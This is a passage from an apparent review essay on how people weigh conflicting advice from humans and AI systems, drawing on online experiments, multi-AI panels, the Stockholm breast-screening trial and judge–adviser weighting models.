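When a peer contradicted the AI, people were about 20 percentage points less likely to follow the AI if it was right, and about 24 points less likely if it was wrong. They hardly distinguished between a peer who was misleading them and one who was correcting the AI. They still sided with the AI more often than with the peer, unlike the pilots and the participants in the stock-price study.

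More oddly, a second adviser's agreement did not significantly increase reliance on the AI in any of the groups, though agreement should normally make a recommendation more credible. When the AI was wrong, people followed it significantly less even though a peer had just endorsed its answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the general level of agreement to judge how good the AI was. If so, each conflict would lower their trust in the AI on other reviews too.

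Many participants also worked too quickly to read the reviews carefully. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, so reading all 20 would take most people more than 20 minutes, but half of the participants finished the whole experiment in under three minutes. They must have taken in something, because they followed the AI more when it was right, but most of them can only have glanced at the text. The results may apply better to people who get two pieces of advice on a question that hardly interests them than to an investor with her own money at stake.

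The main statistical tests also treated all 8,560 decisions as if each came from a different person, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The regression avoids this, so the effect of a contradiction is better established than the changes in overall reliance.

### The same opinion with a different label

In the second experiment, with 516 new participants, Lu and colleagues reused the answers of the peers who agreed most and least. They told some participants that the second opinion came from another worker, and others that it came from another AI model trained differently. Only the first version presented a conflict between a human and a machine.

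Labelling the second opinions as a person's or an AI's had no significant effect on over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. In all four groups that saw second opinions, people under-relied on the main AI more than those who saw none. Two of these groups were also significantly less accurate. One saw opinions that were labelled as another AI's and usually agreed with the main AI, and the other saw opinions that were labelled as people's and usually disagreed with it.

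This doesn't fit well with the stock-price forecasts, where people gave the human's advice more weight when the other source was statistical. The most likely explanation is that the human advisers differed in standing. A worker on the same website has no more expertise than the participant, so the participant has little reason to prefer that worker to a machine. This explanation would also fit Pearson and colleagues' finding that an adviser's described expertise affects whom people trust.

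The two studies differ in many other ways; for example, the machines improved in the 15 years between them. A direct test would keep the AI the same and describe the person who contradicts it as a fellow worker to some participants and as a professional critic to others.

### Choosing to ask

If people always see a second opinion, they also see it when the AI is right, and a contradiction can then only do harm. In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues therefore let some of the 336 participants choose when to see one. Everyone always saw the AI's answer, and these participants could click a button to reveal a peer's.

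About a third of those with the button used it at least once, and those people used it on fewer than half of the reviews. As a result, a second opinion appeared in only about one decision in six.

Lu and colleagues compared everyone who had the button to ask for a second opinion with everyone who did not. Those with the button under-relied on the AI more, while over-reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

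They then matched each of the 31 people who had asked one of the peers who agreed most with the AI to a similar person in the group without the button, based on characteristics such as age, education and knowledge of programming. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches. Accuracy was 73% for those who asked and 69% for their matches, which was not a significant difference. These figures imply that both groups rejected about a fifth of the AI's correct answers, so over-reliance fell here without a rise in under-reliance.

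This evidence is promising but weak. People who click for a second opinion may already doubt the AI, and matching people by age or education does not remove that difference. Some of the matched people would never have clicked. The reported standard deviations also look like those of single decisions rather than of each person's average, so the test may again have treated decisions by the same person as independent.

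The result also did not hold for the peers who agreed least. The 44 people who asked one of these peers over-relied on the AI less than their matches did, but under-relied on it more.

Asking for a second opinion works well only if people can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. The participants could barely tell. Those who asked the better peers did so on 51% of the reviews the AI had got wrong and 47% of those it had got right. Across both groups, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .086).

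The increase in under-reliance among everyone with the button is also puzzling, since most of them never saw a second opinion. Perhaps having the button made people think the AI needed checking, or perhaps the groups differed by chance. A hospital or bank that offers a second opinion on request could give the same impression to clients who never ask for one.

### When the AI contradicts the expert

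In these experiments the AI gave the main recommendation and another adviser questioned it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles in *When AI Disagrees*. They invited 135 American adults to an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that aims to change habits of thought and behaviour. Dr. Alex then offered to consult an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

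The experiment presented a disagreement between a doctor and an AI, but a machine played both parts. According to the Penn State news article *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, the researchers used a chatbot to play the human doctor, Dr. Alex, because they thought it impractical to have real doctors give so many people a consistent session.

When CareBot disagreed, participants saw the medical question as more uncertain, and this was associated with lower trust in the doctor. In an earlier conference paper on the experiment, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) also reported that participants saw the doctor as having less professional autonomy. The effect on uncertainty was strongest among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

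When the second opinion agreed with the doctor's, the recommendation seemed more credible but the doctor seemed lazier. A patient may reasonably wonder why the doctor needed a machine to confirm what he already knew. Penn State attributed the impression of laziness to disagreement, but the abstracts of both papers link it to agreement.

These effects appeared when participants saw Dr. Alex as human-like, as more than half did. Participants who recognised Dr. Alex as a chatbot knew that one program was commenting on another, so they had less reason to think about a doctor's competence or effort.

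Participants rated their impressions but did not have to choose a treatment, so the experiment shows how the conflict affected the doctor's standing, but not whose advice people would follow. Losing some trust in the doctor may have been sensible, because if CareBot is often right, its disagreement is evidence that the doctor may be wrong. Without a known right answer, we can't tell whether participants reacted too strongly.

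Chen suggests that a doctor could mention an AI's disagreement indirectly, for example by saying that one of the tools has highlighted some points worth exploring. That may protect the doctor's standing, but the patient might not realise that the two advisers disagree, and she needs to know that to choose between them. Sundar proposes explaining why the AI might differ, for instance because its data came mostly from white Western patients and she is not one. This seems better because it helps her judge how much weight to give the AI's opinion in her case.

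These studies cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of who is speaking, so they do not show that whoever speaks second undermines whoever spoke first. In Lu and colleagues' first two experiments, both opinions appeared together. No group in their work or in Chen and colleagues' experiment received the same two recommendations in the opposite order.

In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Draper and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to play a student planning a course schedule with an academic adviser. In some versions the adviser made a mistake, and an AI found it. The researchers varied whether the AI checked the adviser's work automatically or only when the adviser asked. The participants then rated the adviser on seven-point scales.

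| What the participant saw | Adviser's expertise | Would use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no AI | 6.36 | 6.36 |
| No mistake, adviser asked the AI | 6.01 | 6.22 |
| No mistake, AI checked automatically | 6.01 | 6.00 |
| Mistake, AI caught it automatically | 5.58 | 5.27 |
| Mistake, adviser asked the AI and it found the error | 4.99 | 4.69 |

Participants viewed the adviser least favorably when the adviser asked for help and was then corrected, although every participant ended up with a valid schedule. Trust in the AI, and in the adviser and AI as a team, did not differ significantly between the versions.

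Kim and colleagues recommend automatic checking, arguing that advisers lose more standing when they are seen asking an AI and it finds a mistake. The evidence for this is thin, with only about 15 people in each version of the study. The adviser who asked and was corrected scored significantly lower than some of the advisers who made no mistake, but not significantly lower than the adviser the AI corrected automatically.

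If the effect is real, it would also give advisers an incentive not to check their plans with an AI. A careful adviser might check before finalising a plan, but clients would then trust that adviser less than one who never checked. Automatic checks would remove the incentive, since advisers would no longer decide whether to risk being corrected.

Here the AI contradicted the human adviser, but participants did not have to choose between them, because the adviser accepted the correction and the AI was always right. The adviser's lower ratings were therefore a fair response to a real mistake. A harder test would have the adviser reject a false alarm from the AI, so that the client had to work out which of them to believe.

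### When the advisers are all AIs

Some recent experiments have given people several AI advisers and no separate human one. They can show how people react when AI advisers disagree with each other, but not whether people prefer humans to machines.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. On the questions where teams could take advice, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

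The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. An AI picked at random from the pair would have been right 59% of the time. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have reached only 78%, so the players were contributing some correct answers of their own.

When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but they switched only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even when one was right.

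Teams failed most often when one of the AIs supported a mistake they had already made. Overall, teams that began with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 3.9% of cases, but the figure rose to 64.5% when one AI backed their wrong answer. We would expect this if people count votes, as participants in the X-ray task may have done.

In these conflicts, choosing the more confident AI was barely better than guessing, because the 16 agents in the tournaments had different builders and a confidence score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. An investor would have the same problem comparing her app's stated confidence with her human adviser's.

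Explanations that cited particular clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers more often. Teams also got better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed, picking the right one in 27% of cases early on and 75% later. The players could see how each AI had performed in earlier rounds, a record that people with a one-off second opinion lack.

*More Isn't Always Better* tested larger panels. In its first study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each AI was right exactly 70% of the time.

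Advice from three AIs led to higher accuracy than advice from one on the income and dating tasks, but not significantly higher on the reoffending task. On the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs brought no further gain. When the five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the tasks.

With three AIs, one dissenter made a large difference to people whose first answer differed from the majority's.

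| Task | Switched to a correct majority: all three agreed | Switched to a correct majority: one dissented | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A dissenting AI helped people keep a correct answer but also made them less likely to correct a wrong one. Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off with a contradicting peer. As in the X-ray task, the dissenter always sided with the participant in these cases, so the effect of its dissent can't be separated from the effect of having an ally.

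It is reasonable to follow a unanimous panel more often than a divided one, because three AIs that agree are more likely to be right. But participants followed the panel too often in the income task, where they abandoned four out of five of their own correct answers when all three AIs disagreed with them. One participant said repeated similar opinions felt like pressure. In a second study with 88 more people, making the AIs seem more human-like did not, on average, increase the pressure to conform.

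A human adviser differs from an AI with human-like wording. A patient whose doctor disagrees with three AI systems knows that the doctor has examined her and can be held responsible for a mistake. She might therefore give the doctor's opinion more weight than a single dissenting program's, or she might still follow the majority. To find out, researchers could repeat the three-AI experiment with a person as the dissenter.

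## Breast screening cases flagged by an AI or by a colleague

In most of the second-opinion experiments, believing the wrong adviser harmed nobody, but in breast screening it can have real consequences. In many European programmes, two people read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and when they disagree, colleagues have to decide whether to call the woman back. At one Stockholm hospital, an AI served as a third reader for 14 months. The radiologists had to settle thousands of disagreements, and biopsies later showed which of the women they called back had cancer.

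### Three readers and a panel

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing each other's answer. If both find it normal, the woman is told so and has no further tests. If either flags it as suspicious, it goes to a consensus discussion, in which two radiologists look at the images together and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Screening finds cancer in about one woman in 200, so most flags are false alarms, and the panel has to dismiss these without missing the cancers.

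Their trial, ScreenTrustCAD, took place at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. An AI made by Lunit also read every examination, and any examination that at least one of the three readers flagged went to the panel. The radiologists did their first readings without knowing the AI's answer. The panel could see the AI's score for the examination and an outline of each area it had marked.

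The panel makes the decision, and the three readers are its advisers. Unlike the investor, the panel members are experts who can examine the evidence themselves. The hospital had 11 breast radiologists and formed panels from whoever was available, so a radiologist could serve on the panel reviewing their own flag. No panel member had the same personal stake in a flag from the AI.

One radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, and their readings led to 4% fewer recalls. These results depend on how the panel handled each flagged case.

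### How often the panel recalled women

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, March 2025) reported the panel's decisions for each combination of flags. It covered 54,991 women, 590 fewer than the first analysis. Radiologists had flagged about 500 of those 590, so most had probably reported a lump.

| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalled | Cancers per 100 flagged |
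|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28 |

Two radiologists and the AI read each examination. When only one of the three flagged it, the panel recalled the woman three times as often if the flag came from a radiologist as if it came from the AI. A panel that simply counted votes would have treated these cases alike, because in each, two of the three readers had passed the examination as normal.

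The panel took the AI's flags into account. It recalled 14% of women when only one radiologist had flagged the examination, 39% when one radiologist and the AI had, and 57% when two radiologists had. Some of each increase over 14% must be due to the images themselves, because an examination flagged by two readers usually looks worse than one flagged by a single reader.

Dembrower and colleagues thought the results suggested "differential reliance" on advice from an AI and from a fellow radiologist, according to *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Lunit's press release, *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* (2025), went further and described a "trust gap". Lunit sells the AI and had reimbursed the hospital's costs for the trial.

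### Whether the panel undervalued the AI

Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a colleague alone. These figures seem to favour the AI most, but they depend on how selective the panel was as well as on the quality of the flags, so they do not show that the AI's flags were six times better. Suppose that 86 of the AI's 1,886 lone flags marked something worrying and the other 1,800 marked nothing of interest. A panel that judged every case correctly would recall only those 86 women. It would then recall few of the women the AI had flagged and find cancer in many of those it did recall, which is the pattern in the table.

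Counting cancers per 100 flagged examinations is fairer, and it puts the AI ahead by about two to one. But this lead rests on only 28 cancers and could be due to chance (p is about .06 to .09, depending on the test). The lead is smaller for invasive cancers, which have spread into the surrounding tissue. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports invasive cancer in 13% of women recalled after a flag from the AI alone and 3.07% of those recalled after a flag from a single radiologist. That is about 11 cancers for the AI and 8 for the radiologist, or 0.6 and 0.4 per 100 flagged examinations.

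However, these counts leave out any cancers among the women the panel did not recall. The panel did not recall 1,800 women flagged only by the AI and 1,595 flagged only by a single radiologist. If both groups included some missed cancers, the true yield of both kinds of flag was higher, but we can't tell from the trial which yield would rise more.

Examinations with two flags provide better evidence. Those flagged by the AI and one radiologist led to 61 cancer diagnoses, compared with 9 from almost the same number flagged by two radiologists, although the panel recalled more women from the second group. Missed cancers are unlikely to explain the difference. For the second group to have had as many cancers as the first, 52 of the 269 women the panel dismissed from it would have needed to have cancer. That is almost one in five, when only one in 40 of the women recalled from that group had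 cancer.

A second flag from the AI was therefore much stronger evidence of cancer than one from another radiologist. This makes sense if radiologists tend to be misled by the same harmless features, because two radiologists would then be more likely to flag the same healthy woman. The panel still recalled a larger share of women when the second flag came from a radiologist.

This looks like a mistake, but it isn't clear which one. The panel may have relied too little on the AI, since it dismissed 388 women whom both the AI and a radiologist had flagged. Or it may have relied too much on its colleagues, since it recalled 351 women without cancer to find nine who had it. Some programmes would consider nine cancers worth that many needless recalls. We would need to know how many of the AI-flagged women the panel dismissed had cancer before concluding that it should have recalled more of them.

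### The threshold and the images

How often a panel should accept an AI's flags also depends on how many flags the AI raises. Lunit's AI scored each examination and flagged those that scored 53.4 or more. Dembrower and colleagues had chosen this threshold using older examinations, so that the AI and one radiologist would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. In the trial, the AI flagged 5.5% of examinations, while each radiologist flagged 4.3% on average.

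With a higher threshold, the AI would have raised fewer doubtful flags. The panel would probably have recalled a larger share of the women the AI flagged, even without trusting the AI any more than before. But some cancers would have gone unflagged. One woman in the trial, aged 49, had a score of 54, only just over the threshold. Both radiologists had passed her mammogram as normal, but the panel recalled her and she had a six-millimetre invasive cancer.

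*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* illustrates how much the threshold matters, using data from Norway. If the AI flagged only the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, about 39% of the flagged women had a cancer that was found at that screening or before the next, and the flags covered 51% of all the cancers. If it flagged the top 10%, the flags covered 80% of the cancers, but only about 6% of the flagged women had one. A panel that recalled one flagged woman in ten would recall far too few in the first case and perhaps about the right number in the second.

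German radiologists accepted an AI's warnings much more often than the Stockholm panel did. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a "safety net" warned radiologists if they read an examination as normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, or 48%, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. This AI issued warnings more selectively than Lunit's, for only 1.5% of examinations. Each radiologist was also reconsidering their own answer, so accepting a warning did not mean siding with a machine against two colleagues, as it did in Stockholm.

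AI companies face some pressure to set thresholds low. A laboratory study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* found behaviour consistent with automation bias. The researchers advised AI companies to focus on avoiding missed cancers, reasoning that readers may dismiss false alarms. If companies follow this advice, panels will have more flags to dismiss, and a low recall rate for AI flags will be an even poorer measure of trust.

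Unlike the French pilots, the panel could also check the advice. It could look at the area the AI had outlined, and it reviewed the woman's medical history. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the low recall rate may not reflect mistrust, because the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. A panel that looks at the outlined area and sees nothing has not clearly undervalued the advice. It has combined the advice with its own judgement, though it may make the same mistakes as its colleagues.

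Dembrower and colleagues suggested in 2023 that panel members were also "nudged towards a negative decision" by knowing that two colleagues had found nothing. Some nudge is appropriate, because the colleagues' opinions are evidence. But if a hospital replaced one radiologist with the AI, the panel would know of only one colleague who had found nothing. It might then recall more of the women the AI had flagged, so the 4.6% may not apply to this arrangement, which is the one that most interests hospitals.

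### What happened to the women the panels dismissed

The number of interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next screening, would help show whether the panel undervalued the AI. If it did, cancer should have been more common among the women it cleared after the AI flagged them than among those it cleared after a radiologist did. Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months, until May 2024 for the last women screened, but they do not appear to have published the results.

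Screening can be expected to miss some cancers even without AI. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues studied 487,118 Norwegian women whose mammograms were read only by radiologists (*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*). Women whom a radiologist had flagged but a panel had cleared had more than twice the usual odds of an interval cancer.

The best available substitute for the Stockholm follow-up is a British experiment with old mammograms. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used examinations of about 45,600 women from two London centres. The women's health over the following 39 months was already known. The researchers compared each examination's two original human readers with a pairing of the first reader and an AI made by Google. Twenty-two readers,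 working in pairs, then settled the flagged cases as they would in practice, a step called arbitration in Britain. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer correctly passed, before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
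| Women without cancer correctly passed, after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The percentages of cancers detected are low because the totals include interval cancers and those found at the next screening, three years later, many of which nobody could have seen at the time. Before arbitration, the AI and a human reader together detected almost ten percentage points more of the cancers than two human readers did. After arbitration, the difference was 1.2 points and no longer statistically significant. Arbitration had removed most of the AI's false alarms, but also most of its advantage in finding cancer early.

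The pairs dismissed 93 women whom the AI had correctly flagged. Screening had originally found cancer in 13 of them, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next screening. This appears to be strong evidence that the pairs undervalued the AI.

However, the AI had often marked the wrong area in women who did have cancer. The location of the cancer was known for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked it. Readers who looked at the marked area and found nothing there were right about that area. In 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer, and these are the most convincing examples of readers rejecting good advice. In another 20 it had marked the cancer along with other areas, which may have made the correct mark less persuasive. The remaining four women each had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked only one.

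In Stockholm, by contrast, the AI had marked the right place in all 19 cancers that it alone had flagged. But these cancers were all in women the panel chose to recall, and a panel is more likely to recall a woman when the AI has marked a visible abnormality. The London figures suggest that the AI's marks would look much less accurate among the women the Stockholm panel dismissed.

Earlier scans also influenced the London readers. These scans were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI. Readers said the scans had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases where they were available. If a mark on a mammogram looked the same three years before, that is usually a good reason to dismiss it. But it may have misled readers about some of these women, because a slow-growing cancer can also look much the same.

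We can estimate how risky the dismissals were from Warren and colleagues' results. With the AI, the pairs dismissed roughly 3,980 women, of whom about 117, or 2.9%, had cancer by the end of the follow-up. With two human readers, they dismissed about 2,390, of whom 56, or 2.3%, had cancer. Among all the women, 1.6% had cancer. We would expect a larger gap between the two dismissed groups if readers had been dismissing good advice from the AI while taking human advice seriously. The comparison is rough, because the women dismissed with the AI include some whom only the human reader had flagged.

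Recalling all 93 women might not have led to 93 earlier diagnoses, because some of the cancers may have been too small to find with ultrasound or a biopsy at the time. The two studies make it likely that panels reject some good AI advice that they could have used, but the evidence that they reject it because it comes from a machine is much weaker.

### Who has the final say

In all these programmes, people settle disagreements, but the rules vary. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied five British screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Three sent only disagreements to arbitration, while two sent every case that a reader wanted to recall. In four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so the second opinion was not independent. An AI that reads without seeing the first decision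 could be more useful in those services simply because its opinion is independent.

Replacing the second reader with an AI would also give panels more conflicts to settle. Kelly and colleagues estimated that total reading time would fall by 32%, but arbitration readings would rise by 60%. In Stockholm, using the AI alongside two radiologists increased the number of examinations sent to the panel by almost half.

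The value of an AI's flag to a panel may also change over time. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI in the background at two London services, with thresholds based on scans from 2016, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the AI then flagged 6.7% and 10%. If panels had been acting on these flags, they would have had good reason to dismiss more of them in the first two weeks than later. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, concludes that whether AI raises or lowers the number of recalls seems to depend on the threshold and on how disagreements are settled, rather than on the algorithm.

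The largest planned test is EDITH, a British trial with 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives May 2026 as the planned start of enrolment. In the first group, two people will read each mammogram, as is usual. In the second, one person will read it and then an AI will check it. In the third, the AI will go first, and its score will determine whether one or two people read the mammogram.

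In EDITH a third expert or a panel will settle any disagreement about whether to recall a woman. If the AI's score is very high, the case will go to arbitration even if the human readers see nothing wrong, so people will always take a second look at the AI's most confident warnings but can still dismiss them. In the group where the AI goes first, the human readers will know its answer before they give their own, so their agreement with it should count for less.

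In another British trial, under the rules in its ISRCTN entry, two human readers work without seeing the results from an AI called Mia. If all three recommend no recall, that decision is final. If all three recommend recalling the woman, the case still goes to an arbitration panel, which can overrule them.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used the randomised Swedish MASAI trial to compare how many cancers were missed with and without AI support. The AI helped to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates of interval cancer as 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The trial showed that the AI-supported programme was not appreciably worse,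 but it did not show how radiologists treated the AI's advice when a colleague disagreed.

EDITH will compare whole programmes in the same way, and its first results are due before the interval cancers are known. To find out whether the source of a flag matters, researchers would need to hide it. They could mark every suspicious area in the same format and tell only a random half of the panels whether each flag came from a radiologist or the AI. If panels recalled more of the women flagged by the AI when they did not know the flag's source, the difference would be due to the label and not to the images.

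## Frameworks for studying the conflict

A screening panel's decision shows which side it took, but not how close it came to taking the other. Numerical answers show more, because a person can move part of the way towards each adviser. Psychologists usually study such answers with the judge–adviser system, which they trace to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The judge, who makes the decision, gives an estimate, hears from one or more advisers and then gives a final estimate. As Lu and colleagues point out, someone using an AI's advice is in much the same position, so the method can easily be used to study advice from machines.

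### Weight of advice

With one adviser, researchers measure influence by the weight of advice. This is the distance the decision-maker moved, divided by the distance between the advice and her first estimate:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the investor expects a share to reach $100, her adviser says $120, and she settles on $108. She has moved $8 out of a possible $20, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored his estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

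*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Moving halfway is best when the adviser is as accurate as the decision-maker and their errors are independent, so people tend to underuse advice even from their equals.

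The ratio can become extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the adviser had said $101 and the investor had ended at $103, the weight would be 3. Researchers often drop such cases or cap the ratio at 1, and the choice of method can change the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports an experiment in which 69 people playing city managers made forecasts, such as the number of applications to a grant programme, and revised them after hearing advice. A single weight fitted to all the rounds was 0.65 for the city's own AI and 0.55 for a human expert. Averaging each person's ratios reversed the order, giving 0.38 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert. The fitted weight depends more on rounds where the advice was far from the person's own forecast. The estimates were very uncertain and the two sources advised on different tasks, so neither order is good evidence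 of a preference.

The weight also measures behaviour, not trust. Prahl (2018) notes in *Mortal Versus Machine* that advice researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. People in Prahl's experiments were generally less happy to get advice from a machine, and the weight does not capture that reaction.

### Weights for two advisers

With a human and a machine adviser, the simplest model treats the final estimate as a weighted average of three numbers:

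final = w₀ × initial + w_h × human + w_m × machine

The weights add up to 1. If none is negative, the model predicts that a conflict ends in a compromise between the lowest and highest numbers.

Researchers cannot work out the weights from a single decision. Suppose the investor starts at $100, her adviser estimates $120, her app estimates $160, and she ends at $126. She has moved $26, so 20w_h + 60w_m = 26. Weights of 0.4 for the adviser and 0.3 for the app fit (8 + 18 = 26), which would mean she treated the two almost alike. Weights of 0.7 and 0.2 also fit (14 + 12 = 26), but they would mean she gave her adviser more than three times the app's influence. She could also have ignored her adviser and given the app a weight of about 0.43.

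Another decision with the numbers arranged differently would help tell the two pairs of weights apart. If the adviser says $160 and the app $120, weights of 0.4 and 0.3 lead to $130, and weights of 0.7 and 0.2 lead to $146. People are less consistent than this, so researchers need many decisions and a regression to find the weights that fit best. Even then, the two advisers' distances from the initial estimate must vary separately. If the app's figure is always three times as far away as the adviser's, researchers can't separate the two weights, however many decisions they collect.

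In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) proposed a regression of this kind whose weights can differ between people and between tasks. They reanalysed an experiment in which people saw three pieces of advice at once, and found no evidence that people weighted the three pieces differently. The experiment was about information from other people, so it doesn't show whether a machine's advice would get a different weight.

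People can seem to prefer one source of advice when they are responding to how far the advice is from their own estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes research suggesting that people ignore the advice furthest from their own estimate and average the rest. The investor would then ignore the app's $160 and settle on $110. She would seem to prefer her human adviser, but she would have ignored him if he had been the one to say $160. People's errors tend to resemble other people's more than a machine's, so the human's figure will often be closer to her own. Rebholz (2023), however, reports that advice at a moderate distance gets the most weight.

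*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* derives the weights in the weighted average from perceived precision, which is high when the decision-maker expects an adviser's errors to be small. Suppose the investor considers her adviser's forecasts twice as precise as her own. If she has no other advice, his forecast gets a weight of 2/3. If she also consults an app whose forecasts she considers as precise as her own, his weight falls to 1/2, and her forecast and the app's get 1/4 each. He has lost influence even though she trusts him as much as before. His weight is still twice her own, and that ratio would fall only if the conflict had damaged her trust in him.

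Some evidence supports this account. *The effects of asymmetry among advisors on the aggregation of their opinions* reports two experiments in which people gave more weight to advisers who had more information or a better record. But Yaniv et al. (2012) write that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Under the precision account, people should rely less on their own opinion with each one added.

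The city manager experiment also had rounds with two advisers, but both were AIs. The human expert only advised alone. In the two-adviser rounds, the fitted weights were 0.35 for the person's own forecast, 0.37 for the city's AI and 0.28 for a personal AI assistant. The weights pool two rounds from each of the 69 people, so they could mean that most people compromised, or that some followed one AI and some the other.

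Conflict should affect confidence as well as the estimate. Estimates of $139 and $141 have the same average as estimates of $120 and $160, but the investor should be less sure of that average when the estimates are $40 apart. *Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions* (Budescu and Rantilla, 2000) presents a model in which confidence falls as the perceived variance of the combined estimate rises. An experimenter who records only the final estimate will miss this change in confidence.

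Most experiments of this kind give people all the advice. In some rounds of the city manager experiment, people had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. They succeeded in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code, and 20 of the 69 people never saw a forecast by typing a code. Some real conflicts probably go unnoticed because the decision-maker never gets the second opinion.

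Human advisers may also adjust their advice in response to the machine's. Suppose the investor expects $100 and gives equal weight to her own figure, her adviser's and her app's. If her adviser also expects $100 but knows that the app will show $120, he can keep her at $100 by saying $80, which exaggerates his disagreement with the app.

### Trust in a person and trust in a machine

Researchers cannot use weights to explain why someone would favour one of two equally accurate advisers, so they turn to theories of trust. An influential 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gives three grounds for trusting a person: ability, benevolence and integrity, which means keeping to principles that the decision-maker accepts. Students rated the convoy officer on the same three grounds. For automation, Lee and See list performance (how well a system works), process (how it works) and purpose (what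 its designers built it to do).

Ability and performance are nearly the same, but the other items on the two lists match only loosely. If the investor's adviser earns commission on every purchase, she may doubt his benevolence. If the app's maker earns money from trades, she may similarly doubt the app's purpose, but that is a doubt about the company rather than the program.

Madhavan and Wiegmann's *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007) reviewed research on both kinds of trust. According to Dreslin and Baweja's *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, the review suggests that people may trust a person over a more accurate computer because they miss the social contact and see the computer as emotionally detached. Dreslin and Baweja argue that a computer has no benevolence or integrity, and that trust in it therefore depends only on its ability and predictability.

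On this view, when a human adviser and an equally accurate machine disagree, more things about the human can count for or against the advice. For example, an investor who suspects that an adviser wants the commission could choose to follow an app with the same track record.

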